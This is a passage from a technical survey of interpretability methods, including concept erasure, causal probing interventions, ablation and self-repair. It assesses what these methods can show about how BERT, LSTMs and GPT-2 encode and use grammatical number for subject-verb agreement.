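The last column of the table comes from a second control. Elazar and colleagues attached a short learned vector for the word's true label to the erased vector, then retrained only BERT's output stage. If accuracy recovers, the erased vector must still contain nearly everything else BERT needed. Accuracy recovered fully for coarse part of speech but reached only 73.78% for dependency labels, so erasing dependency labels must have destroyed other information too.

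Comparing against the intact model's 94% slightly overstates the recovery, because retraining with the extra label also improved the intact model by 3 to 4 points. BERT gained almost 3 points from phrase boundaries even though erasing them had not lowered its accuracy.

This control has a bigger problem with subject-verb agreement, because the subject's number is the answer to the test. A retrained output stage can learn to prefer plural verbs whenever the label is "plural". Accuracy would then recover even if the original model had always made the verb agree with the nearest noun and the erasure had removed that noun's number. The control can show that the vector still distinguishes "greet" from "watch", but not that the original model used the subject's number to choose between "greet" and "greets".

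### What better erasers change

In 2025, Dobrzeniecka and colleagues repeated the experiment for three of the six properties. They also tested mean projection and LEACE, which removed 12 to 45 directions, while INLP removed hundreds. Each cell below gives accuracy after erasure, then accuracy after removing the same number of random directions. The intact model scored 94.12% with the word visible and 56.98% with it hidden.

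| Property | Method | Word visible | Word hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | INLP | 8.74% / 4.67% | 16.96% / 9.24% |
| | Mean projection | 79.49% / 93.98% | 44.61% / 56.70% |
| | LEACE | 86.82% / 93.71% | 48.20% / 56.54% |
| Part of speech, 45 classes | INLP | 14.60% / 4.86% | 13.94% / 4.67% |
| | Mean projection | 65.39% / 93.85% | 34.20% / 56.69% |
| | LEACE | 70.96% / 94.01% | 37.60% / 56.58% |
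| Part of speech, 12 classes | INLP | 72.95% / 90.21% | 33.29% / 54.29% |
| | Mean projection | 86.87% / 94.05% | 48.56% / 56.87% |
| | LEACE | 90.18% / 93.95% | 50.44% / 56.74% |

INLP failed the random control for two of the three properties, because removing random directions lowered accuracy more than erasing the property did. With the other two methods, mean projection and LEACE, random removal lowered accuracy by less than half a point, so nearly the whole drop must come from the particular directions they removed. Erasing dependency labels now lowered BERT's accuracy by 12 points with mean projection and 9 with LEACE, whereas the original test with hidden words gave no evidence either way. Giving the true labels back also restored accuracy more fully, to about 97% for all three properties when the word was visible.

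The original result for fine part of speech (45 classes) was fragile, because the outcome of the random-removal control depended on when INLP stopped. Elazar and colleagues' INLP run stopped after removing 585 directions, and removing that many at random left accuracy at 56%. In the repeat, INLP removed 765 of the vector's 768 dimensions, and removing that many at random left accuracy at 5%.

The new methods give better evidence that BERT uses these properties, but the effect they find is much smaller. With the word visible, erasing dependency labels lowered accuracy by 15 or 7 points, depending on the method, instead of 87. Because mean projection and LEACE differ by a factor of two, the size of the effect remains uncertain. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues report a single run for each experiment, though they say other runs gave similar results.

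General damage is much less of a worry for agreement, because LEACE can erase number by removing a single direction. But that direction could encode more than the subject's number, and a random control wouldn't reveal this.

### Features that usually agree

In most sentences, the noun nearest the verb has the same number as the subject, often because it is the subject. A probe trained on ordinary text can therefore use either noun. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) prove in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that a probe may use a correlated feature even when the intended feature alone would give it perfect accuracy.

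A vector with two units shows why. Let the first unit be +1 for a plural subject and −1 for a singular one, and let the second encode the nearest noun's number in the same way. Suppose the two nouns have the same number in every training sentence, so every training vector is $(1, 1)$ or $(-1, -1)$. Training a support vector machine finds the boundary with the largest margin, which is the distance from the boundary to the closest training vector. A probe that uses only the first unit and a probe with weights $(0.71, 0.71)$ both classify every training sentence correctly, but the first has a margin of 1 and the second has a margin of 1.41. Training therefore produces the second probe, which is supposed to detect the subject's number but gives equal weight to the nearest noun's.

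Adding a few sentences with attractors may not be enough to fix this. Suppose the subject signal in these sentences is twice as strong, giving the vectors $(2, -1)$ and $(-2, 1)$. The best probe still gives the nearest noun half as much weight as the subject. Kumar and colleagues' proof requires the correlation to hold only for the vectors closest to the boundary, though it also assumes that the two features occupy separate units.

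Erasing "subject number" along $(0.71, 0.71)$ turns the vector $(1, 1)$ into $(0, 0)$. If a model ignores the subject and always agrees with the nearest noun, its accuracy on ordinary sentences falls from 100% to chance, and an experimenter would wrongly conclude that it relied on the subject's number. In a real model with hundreds of units, removing a few random directions would hardly affect either feature, so the random control would seem to confirm that conclusion.

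Kumar and colleagues showed that this happens in trained networks. They built classifiers that could not have learned to use a certain feature, because it had the same value throughout their training data. One classifier judged whether two sentences contradict each other, and the feature was the presence of negation words such as "never". Erasing that feature with INLP should have had no effect, but repeated projections reduced the classifier to random guessing whenever the feature and the task label were correlated in the data used for erasure. Accuracy on two tasks with tweets fell below 60%.

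Stopping earlier caused a different problem. In an artificial task where the erased feature was sentence length, the classifier's predictions became more sensitive to length after several rounds of INLP. The two-unit example shows how this can happen. If $s$ is the subject's value and $n$ is the other noun's, the projection changes the second unit from $n$ to $(n-s)/2$, so the subject now influences a model that reads only this unit.

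These classifiers did not predict verbs, but the same reasoning applies to agreement, and we can test it with SP and PS sentences. Suppose a model adds the first unit's value to half the second's and chooses a plural verb if the total is positive. The table gives the total in favour of the correct verb, so a negative number means an error.

| Removed from the vector | SS and PP | SP and PS |
|---|---|---|
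| Nothing | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| The subject's number | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| The nearest noun's number | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| The probe's direction, (0.71, 0.71) | 0 | 0.5 |
| Both numbers | 0 | 0 |

In SS and PP sentences, the model still gets the verb right if it loses either noun's number, so we can't tell from accuracy which one we removed. In SP and PS sentences, losing the subject's number causes errors, while losing the number of the nearest noun (the attractor) makes the model favor the correct verb more strongly. Lu and colleagues saw that improvement in the English LSTM when they removed the attractor's main path. Erasing the probe's mixed direction lowers accuracy only when the nouns match, which is the opposite of what we would expect if the model had lost the subject's number.

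Kumar and colleagues recommend a similar check, which they call a spuriousness score:

$$\psi = \left|\,1 - \frac{\text{accuracy of the tested classifier on the minority group}}{\text{accuracy of a clean classifier on the minority group}}\,\right|.$$

The minority group contains the examples in which the usual correlation doesn't hold. For agreement, these are the SP and PS sentences. A clean classifier is one that doesn't use the correlated feature.

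LEACE has the same problem as INLP. If the nouns match in 90% of sentences, the class averages in the two-unit example are $(1, 0.8)$ and $(-1, -0.8)$. LEACE has to make these averages equal, so it also removes part of the nearest noun's number. Fitting the eraser on balanced sentences solves this. With equally many SS, SP, PS and PP sentences, the averages are $(1, 0)$ and $(-1, 0)$, and LEACE removes only the subject's number.

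### How much else does an intervention change?

Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, measured this problem directly for agreement in BERT. Using sentences from Linzen and colleagues' collection, they changed the encoding of the subject's number at the position of the missing verb. They then applied two further validation probes to the altered vector, one to detect the subject's number and one to detect the nearest noun's. These probes were trained on separate sentences, chosen so that the two numbers were independent.

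Completeness measures how close the first probe's output comes to the intended result, from 0 to 1. For reversal, it is the probability the probe gives to the new number. For erasure the intended result is an even split, so if the probe gives a probability $p$ to "plural", completeness is

$$1 - 2\,|p - 0.5|.$$

For example, an output of 80% plural scores 0.4. Selectivity, also scored from 0 to 1, measures how little the second probe's output changes. The table shows final-layer results, with each method at the setting that best balanced the two scores (the highest harmonic mean).

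| Method | Intervention | Completeness | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | linear reversal | 1.00 | 0.72 |
| Three gradient-based methods | nonlinear reversal | 0.73 to 0.89 | 0.37 to 0.40 |
| INLP | linear erasure | 0.33 | 0.78 |
| R-LACE | linear erasure | 0.30 | 0.78 |

Every method disturbed the nearest noun's number to some extent, and strengthening an intervention past a certain point made it less selective. Canby and colleagues deliberately left the usual correlation between the two nouns in the data they used to fit the interventions, since most experimenters can't remove every such correlation. Balanced data might give better scores. Even a perfect selectivity score would cover only the nearest noun's number, not other features such as tense or meaning.

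The ranking also changed with depth. The gradient-based methods, which follow the slope of a small neural network probe, had the best balance in layers 1 to 9, while AlterRep did best in layers 10 to 12. A method that strikes a good balance in later layers may therefore be a poor choice for earlier ones.

Canby and colleagues conclude that erasure is much less reliable than reversal, but their completeness measure may underrate erasure. They note that no English sentence has a subject without a number, so the validation probes were not trained on vectors like the erased ones. The formula makes this worse because it scores each vector separately. If a probe assigns 90% probability to plural for a random half of the erased vectors and 90% to singular for the other half, its outputs are useless for finding the subject's number, yet completeness is only 0.2. To find out whether number survived,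 we would need to measure how often the probe is still right.

AlterRep reduced BERT's agreement accuracy from 98.6% to nearly zero at most settings, and more reliable interventions generally changed BERT's choices more. This would make sense if BERT uses the subject's number, but a linear change can also affect the verb most directly at the final layer.

*Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues, 2026) reports better scores on these measures for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Pythia-70M, using a method that needs no probe. The method repeatedly moves the hidden vector in the direction that most increases the score of "are" relative to "is". Its success is poor evidence about how the model normally chooses the verb, though it may be a good way to control the verb. At the final layer, this direction is the difference between the two words' output vectors, so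 moving along it would favour "are" even in a model that had never encoded the subject's number.

### Signals the model doesn't normally use

A search that rewards any effect on the output can find a direction that plays no part in the model's normal computation. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, explain how with a network of three hidden units. We can adapt it to agreement by letting $x$ be +1 for a plural subject and −1 for a singular one:

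$$\mathbf{h} = (x,\, 0,\, x), \qquad \text{output} = 0\,h_1 + 2\,h_2 + 1\,h_3 .$$

A positive output means a plural verb. The first unit encodes the subject's number but has no effect on the output. The second could affect the output, but its value is always 0. Only the third passes the subject's number to the output.

The direction $(0.71, 0.71, 0)$ leaves out the third unit. If we replace a plural sentence's coordinate along this direction with a singular sentence's, the vector changes from $(1, 0, 1)$ to $(0, -1, 1)$, and the output changes from $+1$ to $-1$, exactly as if we had changed the subject. The swap uses the number information in the first unit to activate the second, which Makelov and colleagues call a dormant pathway.

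Erasing the same direction is just as misleading. It turns $(1, 0, 1)$ into $(0.5, -0.5, 1)$, and the output drops to 0. The third unit still contains the number and passes it on, but the model can no longer choose a verb because the new signal in the second unit cancels it out. Giving weight to a unit that never varies doesn't help a probe decode number, so the risk is lower for a probe trained only to do that than for methods such as DAS, which train a direction for its effect on the output.

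Makelov and colleagues found such a direction in GPT-2 Small, on the name task that Li and Janson also used to compare ablation methods. The correct answer is whichever of two names is not repeated, so they used DAS to look for a direction that encodes whether the first or the second name is repeated. They searched the hidden units of layer 8's feed-forward block, which earlier work had found to contribute almost nothing to this task, and separately searched the residual stream after that layer. The feed-forward block has 3,072 hidden units but writes to a vector of only 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden units' activations cannot affect the rest of the model. For the residual stream, they treated a direction as having no effect if none of three important attention heads read from it.

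| Swapped with another sentence | Share of the score gap closed | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| All feed-forward units | −8% | 0.0% |
| DAS direction, feed-forward | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its ignored part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Entire residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| DAS direction, residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without its ignored part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Swapping a single direction in the feed-forward block closed nearly half of the gap between the scores of the right and wrong names, while swapping all the block's units slightly widened it. Most of the effect disappeared when Makelov and colleagues removed the part of the direction that doesn't affect the rest of the model. The direction in the residual stream kept most of its effect in the same test. They also found a direction with an even stronger effect in a feed-forward block whose weights they had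 replaced with random numbers, where no learned mechanism could exist.

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion". They argue that natural inputs will usually make a network's vectors vary partly along dimensions that later layers ignore, so a direction that includes such dimensions can still be a faithful description of what the network does.

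Wu and colleagues also argue that the test rejects good directions. In the three-unit network, removing the ignored part of the third unit's direction leaves $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$, and they calculate that swapping along this remainder has only 20% of the original effect. That calculation uses a vector of length 0.45, but the swapping formula requires length 1. When the remainder is scaled to length 1, swapping along it has the full effect. Swapping along the scaled remainder of the misleading direction has the same effect, because the two remainders point the same way. The test therefore gives the same result for the good and misleading directions in this network, which supports Wu and colleagues' doubts about the test, though not their calculation.

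Wu and colleagues object that Makelov and colleagues found nothing in GPT-2, because their direction flips only 4.2% of answers. Lowering the probability of the right name from 50.5% to 50.25% would also close about half the gap between the right and wrong names without changing any answer. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several components usually contribute to an answer, so three components with such an effect could together change it. Even so, with so few flips, this is a weak example of an intervention that appears to succeed. Makelov and colleagues had more success changing which fact GPT-2 XL recalls, but they trained each direction on a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues reasonably object that such a direction may only insert one particular answer.

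The two teams agree on more than the reply's title suggests. Wu and colleagues also found that intervening on a direction in the residual stream after layer 8 flipped about 70% of answers, and that the feed-forward units held hardly any information about the names' positions. Whatever we call the effect, an intervention can change the output through a route that the model doesn't normally use. Neither team tested grammatical agreement, but the suspiciously large effects of DAS directions in Pythia are a reason to check for the same problem in agreement experiments.

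### Controls for a study of agreement

A convincing study needs controls for all the rival explanations. The most useful control is probably fitting and testing the eraser on balanced SS, SP, PS and PP sentences, because random controls can't separate the subject's number from the nearest noun's. The middle column of the table shows the results to expect if the model relies on the subject's number.

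| Control | Expected result | Rival explanation it excludes |
|---|---|---|
| Remove random directions, matched in number and in how much they worsen word prediction overall | agreement suffers much less | general damage |
| Test verb choice apart from number, and words that don't show number | almost no change | general damage |
| Give the subject's number back and retrain the output stage | accuracy recovers | loss of other information needed to choose the verb |
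| Fit the eraser on equally many SS, SP, PS and PP sentences, then probe for the nearest noun's number | the nearest noun's number survives | removal of a correlated feature |
| Erase the nearest noun's number in the same way, and report all four conditions | SP and PS get no worse and may improve | reliance on the nearest noun |
| Swap the entire vector at the same place | at least as large an effect as the chosen direction | a signal created by the intervention |
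| Remove the part of the direction that later layers ignore, scale the rest to length 1 and repeat | most of the effect remains | a dormant pathway |
| Repeat the search in a component with random weights | no direction works as well | a search that can produce the effect anywhere |

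## If accuracy holds, is the feature unused?

When an experimenter erases grammatical number from a hidden vector and agreement accuracy stays the same, the result supports only the conclusion that the model didn't need that encoding at that place, for those sentences, with the rest of the network intact. An encoding that is unnecessary in this sense can still contribute to every verb the model chooses.

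Hao and Linzen acknowledge that when an intervention doesn't change the verb BERT predicts, BERT may still use a linear encoding that their probes failed to find. Their method can therefore never prove that a feature is unused.

### Two units that each suffice

Suppose a model has two number units, A and B. Each is 1 after a plural subject and 0 after a singular one, and the model produces a plural verb if A + B is at least 1. Half the test sentences have plural subjects.

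| Intervention | A + B, plural subject | A + B, singular subject | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 0 | 100% |
| Set A to 0 | 1 | 0 | 100% |
| Set B to 0 | 1 | 0 | 100% |
| Set both to 0 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| Set A to 1 | 2 | 1 | 50% |

Ablating either unit alone doesn't reduce accuracy, because the other is enough. Ablating both makes every verb singular, which is right half the time. Mean ablation, which sets a unit to 0.5, gives the same accuracies. The model makes no errors with one unit at 0.5 and makes every verb plural with both at 0.5.

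A search that ablates one unit at a time therefore misses both. In an LSTM with 1,300 units, that search takes 1,300 runs. Testing all pairs takes 1,300 × 1,299 / 2 = 844,350 runs, and testing all triples takes about 365 million. At one second per run, single units take 22 minutes, pairs take ten days and triples take more than eleven years.

Top-$k$ ablation, which Lakretz and colleagues used on their Italian LSTMs, can't find A and B either. It ranks units by their separate effects, so A and B end up at the bottom, among units that have nothing to do with number. The Italian result still holds because accuracy collapsed, which means no intact copy can have been sufficient for those sentences. The limitation matters when top-$k$ ablation finds no effect. In the English LSTM, Lakretz and colleagues identified the ten short-range units by their output weights and activity before ablating them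 together.

Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, traces the problem to the definition of causation behind ablation, which counts something as a cause only if the effect would not have happened without it. Suppose Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment. Either rock alone would have broken the bottle, so by this definition neither rock caused it to break. Philosophers call this overdetermination, and units A and B are an example. In a related case, preemption, Suzy's rock arrives first, and Billy's makes a difference only if hers is missing. Some network components act as backups in this way.

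Mueller suggests a greedy search as a compromise. It ablates the unit whose loss does the most damage, tests all the others with that unit still off, and continues from there. Ten steps take about 13,000 runs. The search can uncover a backup if losing the main unit does at least some damage, but with A and B, the first step gives no useful information.

He also recommends injecting a feature where it is absent, not only removing it where it is present. The last row of the table shows why. Setting A to 1 after a singular subject makes the verb plural, so A has an obvious effect in the same sentences where ablating it could do nothing.

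It isn't clear how often language models contain exact duplicates like these. In 2024, Mueller wrote that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. He expected components' effects to add up in most cases, so that each component has a small effect of its own. An experimenter can then detect these effects by measuring the odds of the two verb forms, even when accuracy doesn't change.

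*Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) found this pattern in models that answer questions about pictures that contradict general knowledge. In Qwen-VL 7B, 21 attention heads favour the answer from general knowledge. Ablating individual heads reduced that answer's lead, but 85.5% of the answers that changed when all 21 heads were ablated did not change no matter which single head was ablated. In PaliGemma 3B, the figure was only 35.3%, and one head accounted for 60.3% of the group's effect, so the degree of redundancy depends a good deal on the model.

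When the copies lie in one hidden vector, removing a direction can remove them all at once. *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) tested this in a language model with an unusual feed-forward layer. Ablating a unit that separates function words like "the" from content words barely changed the model's predictions (by less than 0.001 nats). Removing the corresponding direction from the layer's output did 148 times as much damage as removing a random direction. Random directions often do hardly any damage, so the ratio overstates the effect, but removing the direction clearly did more damage than ablating the unit.

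### Probes that find only one copy

Removing a direction works only if it covers every copy of the feature that the model uses, and a probe may have found only one. Tucker, Eisape and colleagues (2022), in *When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?*, describe a vector that encodes a sentence's structure twice. If the probe uses one copy and the model uses the other, changing the vector to alter the probe's output has no effect on the model's output. A linear probe with a penalty on large weights will tend to use both copies, but a larger probe network may not.

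To look for such copies, they split the 768 units of BERT's layer 4 vectors into two halves and estimated how much information each half contains about a word's depth in the sentence's tree. The first half contained 2.2 nats (1 nat is 1.44 bits), the second 2.6, and the whole vector only 2.7. Nearly all the information about depth in one half is also in the other.

Their solution is the dropout probe. For each batch of examples, training sets a new random share of the probe's inputs to zero, so a probe that relied on one copy would often fail. The trained probe uses both copies, and an intervention based on it changes both.

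These probes overturned two null results. In 2021, Tucker, Qian and Levy had found that depth probes did not consistently affect BERT's choice of verb, and that no probe consistently affected a BERT model trained to answer questions. With 40% of the inputs dropped, depth probes clearly shifted BERT's preference between singular and plural verbs, and dropout probes also changed the question-answering model's answers. Part of the improvement came from longer training. Even without dropout, probes for the distance between words had a small effect on the answers, which shrank when the researchers cut training from 100 passes to the earlier study's 30. Dropout made the probes worse at decoding the tree, so the most accurate probe isn't necessarily the best one for testing what a model uses.

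One of their tests depends on agreement. The model reads "The person saw the keys by the cabinet which were green" and answers the question "What was green?" Only the plural "were" shows that the answer is the keys. Adjusting the model's vectors to fit the correct syntax tree improved its answers.

But in two models that judge whether one sentence follows from another, no dropout rate shifted the probabilities by more than one percentage point. Both models gave the same answer to every test item, so the null result may reflect the test as much as the models. A dropout probe that uses everything related to a feature is also likely to pick up correlated features, so a positive result needs especially careful checks of selectivity.

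### Later layers can compensate

A model may also make up for a missing component after the ablation. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied this in a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family, using 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact, such as the sport Honus Wagner played. They compared each layer's direct and total effects. The direct effect is how much the layer's output itself adds to the score of the model's top answer. The total effect is how much that score changes when they replace the layer's output with its output for another prompt and recompute the later layers.

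For most prompts and layers, the total effect of ablating a layer was smaller than the direct effect. We would expect it to be at least as large, since ablating a layer can also disrupt later layers. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 led attention layer 20 to contribute more. McGrath and colleagues named this compensation the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads. Late feed-forward layers, which normally lower the top answer's score, also lowered it less after an ablation. In the middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost score.

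The relationship was strongest at layer 23 of 32, where compensation explained 92% of the variance in the later layers' changes. Nearly all of the response there came from feed-forward layers, so the metaphor of growing new heads fits this case poorly. The model was trained without dropout, so compensation can't simply have been learned from training with missing parts.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated single attention heads instead of whole layers and used ordinary text instead of facts. Their main experiment covered a million tokens of Pythia-1B's training text, and they repeated it in other models. They define self-repair as

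$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta s - \Delta d,$$

where $\Delta s$ is the change in the correct word's score and $\Delta d$ is the change in the head's direct contribution. If a head contributes 0.5 and ablating it lowers the score by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.3.

On the 2% of tokens where each head contributed most, many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but the amount varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes the repair exceeded the head's original contribution, so ablating the head improved the prediction.

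Some of this repair is just a side effect of rescaling. Before it computes the scores, the model divides its final vector by a number $S$ proportional to the vector's length, a step called LayerNorm. Removing a head's output usually shortens the vector, so the model divides by a smaller number $S'$ and everything that remains becomes larger:

$$\Delta s = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)s + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta d .$$

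Suppose the correct word's score $s$ is 15, the head contributes 0.5, and $S/S'$ is 1.02. Ablating the head changes the score by $0.30 - 0.51 = -0.21$ instead of $-0.5$, so more than half the loss disappears even though no other component's output has changed. Rushing and Nanda estimate that LayerNorm offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, but they consider this a rough guide. For one head in Pythia-160M, the vector shrank on 91% of the selected tokens under resample ablation, 99% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation.

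However, rescaling can't explain why agreement accuracy survives. It multiplies the scores of "is" and "are" by the same factor, so, ignoring any constant bias, it doesn't change which is higher.

Another mechanism is erasure by later neurons. If a head adds 1 to a score and a neuron that responds to the head subtracts 0.7, removing the head also removes the subtraction, and the score falls by only 0.3. Whether this counts as repair is debatable, because 0.3 was also the head's net contribution in the intact model. In Llama-7B, the most important of the 11,008 neurons in the last feed-forward layer offset 10% of one head's effect in over 40% of cases.

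Neither study tested agreement. The closest evidence comes from Lasri and colleagues, who erased grammatical number at the masked position in layer 8 of BERT and found that later layers recovered it from other words.

Partial compensation may hide a component's role if accuracy is the only measure. Suppose the correct verb leads by 4 points and one layer adds 5 points to that lead. If later layers didn't compensate, ablating that layer would reduce the lead to −1 and the model would choose the wrong verb. If they restore 70% of the loss, the lead is still 2.5 and accuracy doesn't change.

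### Erasing the wrong thing

Linear erasure can also leave a nonlinear encoding untouched. Suppose that plural subjects produce the vectors (1, 1) and (−1, −1) equally often, and singular subjects produce (1, −1) and (−1, 1) equally often. Both classes have the average (0, 0), so LEACE doesn't change any vector. Linear probes can't improve on a constant guess, yet a model that multiplies the two units always gets the verb right.

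A small neural network trained as a probe would detect the failure. This explanation is less likely than the others for grammatical number, because swapping one linear coordinate in a small Pythia model had almost the same effect as swapping the whole vector. It is harder to dismiss for clause structure.

Using directions from the wrong position can also give a null result, as Hao and Linzen found in BERT's top layers. Testing the wrong layer can do the same. If Ravfogel and colleagues had tested only layer 11, they might have concluded that BERT doesn't use clause boundaries to predict the verb.

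### Tests that are too easy

The English LSTM has two long-range units that are crucial in some sentences but make no difference in "the boys greet". A longer sentence isn't necessarily a better test. Ablating unit 776 lowered accuracy by about 21 points on phrases like "the boys near the cars greet", but by less than 10 when an adverb came before the verb, as in "the boys near the cars kindly greet". Lakretz and colleagues don't explain the difference, but it shows how much an ablation's result can depend on the choice of sentence.

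The number of sentences tested also matters. If an ablation causes no new errors in $n$ sentences, we can be about 95% confident that it causes errors in fewer than $3/n$ of such sentences. This limit is 0.5% for the 600 sentences that Lakretz and colleagues used per condition, and 7% for the 41 original English sentences of Gulordava and colleagues.

### From "not necessary here" to "not used"

To test whether a second copy explains a null result, the experimenter has to ablate several candidates together. A single joint ablation could still miss two units that contribute +1 and −1 to the verb's score, since removing both leaves the score unchanged. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) sets a stricter standard, under which a set of components is unimportant only if the model's output stays the same whichever of them the experimenter ablates, fully or partly. Testing every combination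 is impossible, so the method tries random combinations and also searches for the most damaging one.

Reversal can detect an encoding that ablation misses, but the experimenter should try it on both singular and plural subjects. In the two-unit model, reversing A flips the verb only after a singular subject. If erasing an encoding has no effect but reversing it flips the verb, the model probably uses the encoding and also has another source of the same information. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) shows, in theory and in a small trained network, that patching and ablation can disagree about the same component.

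If copies may exist at other positions or in later layers, the intervention has to cover those too. Measuring the effect closer to the intervention also helps. In Mueller's example, a falling boulder makes a hiker duck, and ducking saves her life, but the boulder doesn't save her life. Similarly, a feature can change a later component without changing the verb. In the LSTM, ablating syntax unit 1150 alone did not stand out in the accuracy scores, but an effect might be visible in the gates of the number units.

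Harder test sentences should have an attractor between the subject and verb and no other clues to the subject's number. In BERT, a second verb that agreed with the subject was enough to cancel the effect of changing the subject's encoding.

A null result is more convincing if the same test can detect damage from something else. In *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (2026), disabling the attention heads that seemed to encode gene regulation had no effect on a model of gene activity, while disabling 20 random heads significantly lowered its score. Two other kinds of intervention also had no effect, and the study argues that this agreement makes the null result much stronger. The agreement makes it unlikely that the result is due to a flaw in one method, but all three methods could miss information the model uses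 if it has a redundant copy elsewhere.

What a null result can show depends on the feature. A model that chooses the right verb in both SP and PS sentences, with no other clue available, must use the subject's number in some form. If an ablation doesn't disrupt agreement, it must have left at least one sufficient encoding of number intact. But a model might choose the right verb without ever using tree depth, and repeated null results from joint, well-placed interventions on hard sentences would be evidence that it doesn't use tree depth.
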